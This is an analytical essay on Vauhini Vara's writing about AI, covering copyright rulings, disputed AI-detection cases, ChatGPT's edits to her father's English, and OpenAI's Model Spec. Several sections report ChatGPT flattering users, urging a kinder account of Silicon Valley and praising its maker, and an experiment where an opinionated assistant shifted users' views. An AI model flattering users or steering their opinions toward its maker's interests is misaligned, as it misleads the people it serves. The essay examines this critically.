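Two federal judges in San Francisco reached different views of that harm in June 2025, in rulings that don't bind other judges. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded at least seven million pirated copies, later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over the piracy. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had too little evidence of harm. But he accepted that large numbers of AI books could harm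 authors by competing with their books, even without copying a sentence. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of this harm, known as "market dilution".

Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their results as the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing. He had guessed that famous authors with distinctive styles would be hard to replace, but the results suggest otherwise. However, the study measured preferences between short, unlabeled excerpts, and a court would want evidence about sales. The researchers acknowledge that readers might choose differently if they knew which excerpt came from a machine.

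Vara discusses Chakrabarty's proposed remedy, a ban on fine-tuning models on an author's books to imitate that author. Under his paper's proposal, companies could still include books in general training data if they blocked imitations of individual authors. The paper also suggests that fair use could depend on prominently disclosing that a text is AI-generated. A ban would address the most effective imitations in the study and give authors like Díaz a clear right to enforce. It would do less for everyone else, because the study's general readers already rated prompted text as better written, and prompting needs no fine-tuning.

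Vara herself calls for collective demands. Her position follows from her reading of Ngũgĩ and from the *Journal* episode, in which she could do nothing alone about a contract she had already signed. It is less specific than Chakrabarty's proposed ban, which a legislator could draft. Writers would first have to agree on what to demand, and Sudowrite's users would not ask for the same thing as Rebecca Makkai, one of the novelists who denounced the product.

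### Undisclosed AI text in print

In 2026 Vara turned to AI-generated text published without a label. Her first case was a "Modern Love" column in *The New York Times* by Kate Gilgan, about losing custody of her son. According to Vara's *Atlantic* article *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times* (2026), Chakrabarty ran the column through Pangram, which estimated that AI had generated more than 60% of it. Vara tried four other detectors. Two gave an estimate of 30%, one detected no AI, and one flagged possible AI use without giving a percentage.

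Gilgan's account was more useful than the five scores. According to Livingstone's *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column*, she told Vara that she had asked ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots for "inspiration and guidance and correction" but had not pasted in any AI text. Vara had used GPT-3 for help with a painful memory too, but readers of "Ghosts" could see which sentences were hers. The *Times* later barred freelancers from using AI the way Gilgan had.

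The column was not an isolated case. Landymore's *Study* describes research that used Pangram to estimate that 9% of new articles in American newspapers were at least partly AI-generated. Opinion pieces at the *Times*, the *Journal* and *The Washington Post* were more than six times as likely as newsroom articles to contain AI text. The proportion of largely AI-written columns still seems small. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that, of 310 guest columns from one month at those three papers, Pangram rated ten as at least 80% AI and another forty as partly AI.

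The cases in fiction were harder because the writers denied using AI. In *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026), also for *The Atlantic*, Vara reported that readers suspected three of the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose stories *Granta* had published online, of using AI. Only one of the three answered her, and denied using AI at any stage. The Commonwealth Foundation asked the winners to confirm that they had not used AI, and accepted their word. It refused to use detectors because it considered them fallible and would have had to put the stories into an AI product without the writers' permission.

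In October, a month after *Businessweek* published her profile of Pangram, Vara relied on its software in an *Atlantic* article about "The Blue Fighter", which had won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), she wrote that the story had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that Pangram flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work. In allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), he traced it to a poem he had read during a residency in Ghana and to his father's decision to leave accounting.

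Pangram claims to mislabel human writing only once in 24,000 cases, and it did not misclassify any of the human excerpts in Chakrabarty's study. A flag would be strong evidence of AI use if that rate held everywhere, but Emily Bender's *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) points out that an error rate measured on one set of texts may not apply to another, and criticizes the company for publishing tests that cover only one type of error. She also sees racism in the demand that Black authors in particular prove they wrote their own work. The software can also be inconsistent. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how it labeled about 300 words of his 5,000-word essay as entirely AI but cleared the full essay.

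On November 11 the Caine Prize announced on its *Press* page that the award would stand. A forensic investigator had analyzed the metadata of four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The prize had also interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. The prize found no evidence of AI use.

Draft histories are fallible too, but they are stronger evidence than prose because they bear directly on how a story was written, which is what authorship depends on in Vara's account. She called Kundizeza's story "maudlin and full of tired tropes", but people write stories like that without help. Less than a year earlier, her own friends had mistaken her sentences for a machine's.

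## Corporate AI tools, selfhood and agency

*Searches* focuses more on people who use AI products to write and think than on readers misled by unlabeled AI text. In its description of the book, the publisher warns that technology companies have reshaped human language and "could steal it from us".

Vara makes her case through stories and documents rather than as a formal argument, but it has roughly four premises:

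1. People work out who they are, and show it to others, partly through language.
2. A few companies now supply a growing share of that language.
3. Their products reflect the companies' interests and values.
4. People who rely on a product's words tend to drift toward the opinions and style built into it.

If all four hold, relying on AI products can change how people speak and see themselves, in ways that suit the companies.

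Few people would dispute the first premise. For the second, *What Was AI?* in The Yale Review cites OpenAI's report of nine hundred million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026. Vara also thinks it matters that these companies own what they supply. She told PEN America that nobody owns language, so people oppressed by the powerful through language can remake it for themselves, as Salman Rushdie urged Indian writers to do with English. But AI is expensive to build and run, so using it enriches its investors. The other two premises need more evidence, and her examples support them unevenly.

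### The conversations with ChatGPT

Vara sold *Searches* as a set of experiments with the traces people leave in technology products. It includes her Google searches; "A Great Deal", made up of her Amazon reviews of products such as fig bars and crew socks; and "Elon Musk, Empire", a list of the interests that X had inferred from her activity, including Beyoncé and agriculture. In "Resurrections", she used AI to create pictures of undocumented moments in her family's past. Publishers Weekly's *Searches* (2025) found that the pictures' uncanniness exposed the technology's lifelessness.

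Vara's editor at the time, Lisa Lucas, thought readers needed more explanation, so Vara drafted the chapters of memoir and reporting in about a month, she told Counter Craft. Lucas also wondered what would happen if Vara fed the book to ChatGPT. Vara was horrified, then decided that this might be the most extreme form of the complicity she was writing about. She gave ChatGPT the finished chapters two at a time and pretended to want advice on a work in progress. She described this to PEN America as a performance about how people and such products can manipulate each other.

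ChatGPT suggested a kinder account of Silicon Valley and praised Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes it. These responses seem biased toward the company, but Vara says she cannot know why ChatGPT produced them. She told Counter Craft that models are black boxes and that even she finds it hard to analyze their output for bias.

One more ordinary explanation is that editors often ask critical writers for more balance. Another is that ChatGPT was positive about most things. Vara compared its manner to what was expected of her in customer service jobs, where her bosses told her to put an optimistic spin on things. She told Khosla that she is an optimist too, but that she hopes for a different future, whereas ChatGPT describes the present as basically fine.

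Flattery explains the advice less well, because a chatbot that was only flattering Vara would have endorsed her criticism of Silicon Valley. Flattery was, however, a fault in ChatGPT around that time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025, four days after releasing it, because the model had become too agreeable.

One way to test whether ChatGPT was defending its own industry would be to give it equally harsh chapters about oil companies or OpenAI's competitors. If it asked for kindness there too, the more likely cause would be general blandness rather than a special defense that OpenAI had built in. Even then, ChatGPT would still be softening criticism of the company that made it.

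### "Then only"

Vara's father used ChatGPT to edit an email to her. He had read the passages of the manuscript about him and found them superficial and "dry", with "no spice and no gravy". He wrote that a writer has to spend time with people: "Then only you can produce great work." ChatGPT changed this to "Only then can you produce great work." The original word order is standard in Indian English, and Vara thought it sounded much more like him.

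This email is her best-documented example, because her father sent her both versions. It shows that ChatGPT replaced one dialect with another. Her explanation, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT largely on American English, is plausible but does not involve anyone's commercial interest. The email fits better with a broader claim she made to PEN America, that technology companies reinforce white, patriarchal values.

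An experiment supports her worry about style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Indian participants also saved less effort by using the suggestions than American participants did.

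But Vara's father seems to have felt that ChatGPT helped him express himself better, and he used it to object to his daughter's portrait of him. Another time, he sent her ChatGPT's list of reasons for the oppression of Dalits, the community the family belongs to. Judging the answer against what he already knew, he added that it was "100% correct".

The pressure to sound less Indian is also older than ChatGPT. Vara's mother joined a PhD program in Canada, where a professor doubted that she had written her own papers because she could not explain them eloquently aloud. She was afraid to speak because people kept asking her to repeat herself, and she quit. In "Ghosts", Vara's sister teaches her to pronounce English so that she sounds less Indian. People who have faced this prejudice have good reason to want software that supplies standard English, but if everyone uses it, readers will have even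 less chance to get used to other kinds of English.

It also matters who chooses whether to use the tool. Vara told Counter Craft about software that makes call-center workers sound American. Employers can impose that software on their workers, whereas Vara's father could send her his original sentence.

### Whether borrowed words change minds

Vara cites a Cornell experiment as evidence that AI can influence opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant set up to favor one side. Vara recalls that those with an assistant were twice as likely to take its side in their writing.

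Participants' own opinions also shifted in a survey afterwards, which matters more for Vara's argument about the self. Laziness could explain why someone accepted a suggested sentence without believing it, but not why their opinions changed in the survey. Still, the experiment covered one short task and does not show how long the change lasted or whether it would occur with more firmly held beliefs.

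Vara thinks she escaped this influence in "Ghosts" because she had been writing for about twenty years and understood roughly how the model worked. She doubts she could have escaped it when she was starting out. Her explanation is plausible, but one essay cannot establish it, especially since the experiment suggests that people can adopt an assistant's view without meaning to.

She also told Counter Craft about a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, in which workers found that AI hurt their ability to think critically and solve problems on their own. The paper's full title, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* by Lee and colleagues (2025), is more modest, mentioning only effects on confidence and a self-reported drop in mental effort. People can report less effort on a task without having lost any ability. An MIT experiment from the same year measured behavior more directly.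 According to Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, a reprint of a 2025 *n+1* essay, participants who wrote with ChatGPT struggled to quote what they had just written and kept using the same few phrases. The MIT researchers warned of a long-term "cognitive debt", but how well people remember an essay they barely wrote is weak evidence of what happens to them over years.

Vara said she did not want to theorize about what ChatGPT does to people's brains, and pointed out that solid research on social media and teenagers arrived long after teenagers had started using it. She relies on the simpler point that she writes to find out what she thinks, so if ChatGPT produces the text, she never finds out. This is convincing about drafting but less so about editing, since her father knew what he wanted to say before ChatGPT moved his words around.

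### The relative's email and the Model Spec

Vara's "ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism", published in *The Atlantic* in December 2025, begins with an email from a relative who had heard about an interview she gave on AI. Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* quotes the email, which praises how she "thoughtfully balanced the benefits of AI", including its help with creativity and multilingual communication. Vara had actually been critical of AI in the interview. She recognized the flattery, the LinkedIn-style wording and the em dashes as signs of AI-generated text.

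If Vara was right about that, a relative used a company's product to write to her and sent back a more cheerful version of her own opinions. The email does not show why the tone changed. That depends partly on what the relative typed, and thank-you notes tend to be positive anyway.

The essay then discusses the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidance for its models, which since 2024 has included the instruction to "assume an objective point of view". In September 2025 OpenAI added that the assistant draws inspiration from "humanity's history of innovation", that progress and technology "have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth", and that the assistant strives to help continue that momentum. Vara thinks this addition is hard to reconcile with objectivity.

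Two months before the change, OpenAI explained in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) what it meant by objectivity. On topics with competing political, cultural or ideological views, ChatGPT should help people explore several perspectives without steering them toward one worldview. Users can adjust its tone, but this should not change the facts. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should not simply echo the user, and that the company was developing tests of political bias based on everyday use.

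OpenAI could reply that objectivity concerns the assistant's answers, while the added passage concerns its character. A doctor can be inspired by the history of medicine and still tell patients about side effects. But the passage also makes a claim about history, and the word "consistently" is disputable. Technology has done harm as well as good, and its benefits have been uneven. If someone asks whether technology has made people better off, an assistant that already assumes the answer cannot treat the question as open. OpenAI has a financial stake in that answer, so the passage is Vara's best evidence that a company has written its interests into a product.

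However, OpenAI added the passage after her relative's email arrived in the summer, so the passage cannot explain the email. It also does not show that ChatGPT became more enthusiastic about technology. Showing that would require comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same questions before and after the change.

Vara also draws on *Objectivity* (2007), by the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. In a passage quoted by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, they compare objectivity to an "improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". OpenAI's version of objectivity also combines mismatched parts, since accurate facts and a balance of perspectives conflict whenever the evidence strongly favors one side. Deleting the September passage would remove an obvious bias, but OpenAI would still have to decide which questions count as open.

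### Exploited and willing

Vara told PEN America that the book's underlying question was whether using these companies' products makes people complicit in the companies' exploitation of them, of others and of the planet. If so, she wanted to know whether people could escape that complicity by using the products for their own purposes.

Vara agrees both with critics who say that technology companies exploit their users and with the companies' reply that people choose to use their products because they get something they want. She told Kirkus Reviews that anyone who complains of exploitation must also face the harder fact that "we are using these products of our own volition".

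Vara uses herself as the example because she found few people to interview who were neither boosters nor hardcore critics. She could have turned off Google's record of her searches, which goes back to 2005, but she likes having it. She lets Amazon keep her history because it makes shopping easier. According to Culture Study, she explains in the Amazon chapter why she needed to buy from the company even though she tries not to. She uses ChatGPT to find a word on the tip of her tongue, but never to write prose she calls her own. She also used Pangram in her article on the Caine Prize, whose chair, Ellah Wakatama, told Vara she wanted proof that "does not come from a machine", according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026).

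Her search history shows what a user can get out of this bargain. She told PEN America that such archives are limited because they hold only what has monetary value for the companies. But hers included the query "what should a person be", which she used in an essay.

When PEN America asked whether ChatGPT had understood her selfhood after reading the book, Vara said that it had not by her own definition, but that it had "a great sense" of it by the companies' definition, which she takes to be whatever they can make money from. The second answer is more of a joke than a finding, because reading a manuscript does not tell a company what its author will buy. ChatGPT had also got basic facts about her wrong. In her 2023 *New York Times* essay, *One Year In and ChatGPT Already Has Us Doing Its Bidding*, she recalls it saying that she was born in California.

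Vara's view of agency may give the companies too much credit, since they spend heavily to shape people's choices. Her own reporting illustrates this. She was nostalgic for the internet of the 1990s until she learned that AOL, which her family used to get online, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mailing out disks that offered free hours.

Vara replies that if people are making choices, as the companies insist, they can make different ones, individually and together. It follows less easily that they can do so together. One person can stop using Amazon right away, but that will have little effect on the company. Changing what Amazon does requires many people to act at once, and having individual choices does not give them a way to organize.

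### Access and control

OpenAI's *AI for human agency* describes a gap between what the company's tools can do and what most people use them for. It reports that the typical "power user" uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user, and says these users can produce more economically valuable work as a result. OpenAI argues that the better society closes the gap, the more people will "empower themselves". Agency here means being able to get more done. For Vara, it also means having a say in whether people use the tools and on what terms, and someone can get more done without gaining that say.

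She makes a similar distinction about "democratization", a favorite word of technology companies. Products like ChatGPT and Google give large numbers of people something useful, she told Khosla, but their design sends much more wealth and power to the people who control them. She thinks most executives who use the word probably believe it, and that it also serves their interests.

Vara offers Wikipedia as a counterexample. It is nonprofit, anyone can read or edit it, and it does not exploit its users' personal information. She acknowledges that its contributors are disproportionately white, male and English-speaking.

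Wikipedia shows that a very popular product does not have to enrich its owners. It is a less useful model for AI because volunteers can write an encyclopedia in their spare time but cannot supply the computing power for a leading language model. A public or nonprofit version of ChatGPT would need a government or very large donors to pay for it, and those funders would also have their own interests.

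### OpenAI's outreach to writers

In August 2024 Jay Dixit, a former journalist who worked on OpenAI's community team, emailed Vara to say that "Ghosts" had moved him. He thought it could inspire other writers to use ChatGPT as a "creative collaborator" that would spark their own creativity rather than generate copy. On a video call, he told her that he planned to promote published work written with AI and to recruit authors who could advise on the product. The team would also have people assigned to visual artists, educators and internet creators. Vara later found an advertisement for a similar job working with visual artists, which paid $190,000 to $240,000 a year.

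Vara asked why OpenAI was courting artists instead of physicists or retail workers. Dixit said that physicists already used ChatGPT, but that many writers and artists were skeptical, "rightly so", and risked "being left behind" by avoiding it.

Vara suspects another motive. She told Khosla that she did not know how the companies would explain themselves, but that novel-writing seemed too small a market to justify the effort. Artists, though, have influence and have been among AI's loudest critics. Dixit's answer, that the outreach was aimed at skeptics, is consistent with her suspicion, but also with ordinary marketing, which concentrates on people who have not yet bought the product.

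At first she dismissed his warning as what a hired propagandist would say. Then she conceded that the risk was real, especially since publishers were already giving in. Her former employer's owner had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI three months earlier.

But Dixit's advice does not follow from the risk. A writer who learns to use ChatGPT may keep up with others who use it, but if everyone does so and publishers then expect more work for the same money, no writer is better off. In the PEN America interview, Vara advised writers to stay true to their values and remember that no single future is inevitable.

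### Whether the book gives ChatGPT too much standing

Dixit read "Ghosts" as an advertisement for collaboration, and some reviewers took the conversations in *Searches* for an embrace of AI. City AM's article *Searches* (2025) says that using ChatGPT to write about ChatGPT is already a cliché, though Vara may have been the first to do it. A more serious complaint is that by asking a chatbot for its opinion of her book and printing the answers, Vara treats it as the kind of reader she says it cannot be.

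*Large Language Muddle* does not mention Vara, but it attacks a kind of writing that resembles hers, which it calls the "AI-and-I essay". In these essays, a worried writer tries a chatbot, is reluctantly impressed, and ends up resigned to a future with AI. *Large Language Muddle* argues that editors should stop publishing them, that people who press a chatbot for better answers are doing unpaid work for its owner, and that writers should refuse to use AI and make its use shameful.

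*Searches* fits only part of this description. Vara tries the product and admits its appeal, but she is not resigned, and she cares as much as *n+1* does about who owns it. The charge of unpaid work is harder to rebut, since Vara herself notes that OpenAI can use people's chats to improve ChatGPT unless they opt out.

Vara defends the conversations by saying she meant them as critique and was playing a part. Robbins (2025), who interviewed her about the book, read it that way, writing that it looks like a collaboration but "soon reveals itself as an interrogation". But an author's intention cannot settle how a book affects its readers, and Vara accepts this. She told PEN America that author and reader create a text together, even if part of her wants to tell some readers they have got it wrong.

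Unlike a refusal, the conversations let readers see ChatGPT's advice next to the chapters it was about and decide for themselves whether a kinder account of Silicon Valley would have been more accurate. But they also make the book somewhat less valuable as evidence, because ChatGPT was responding to a character who wanted help and might have answered a plain question differently.
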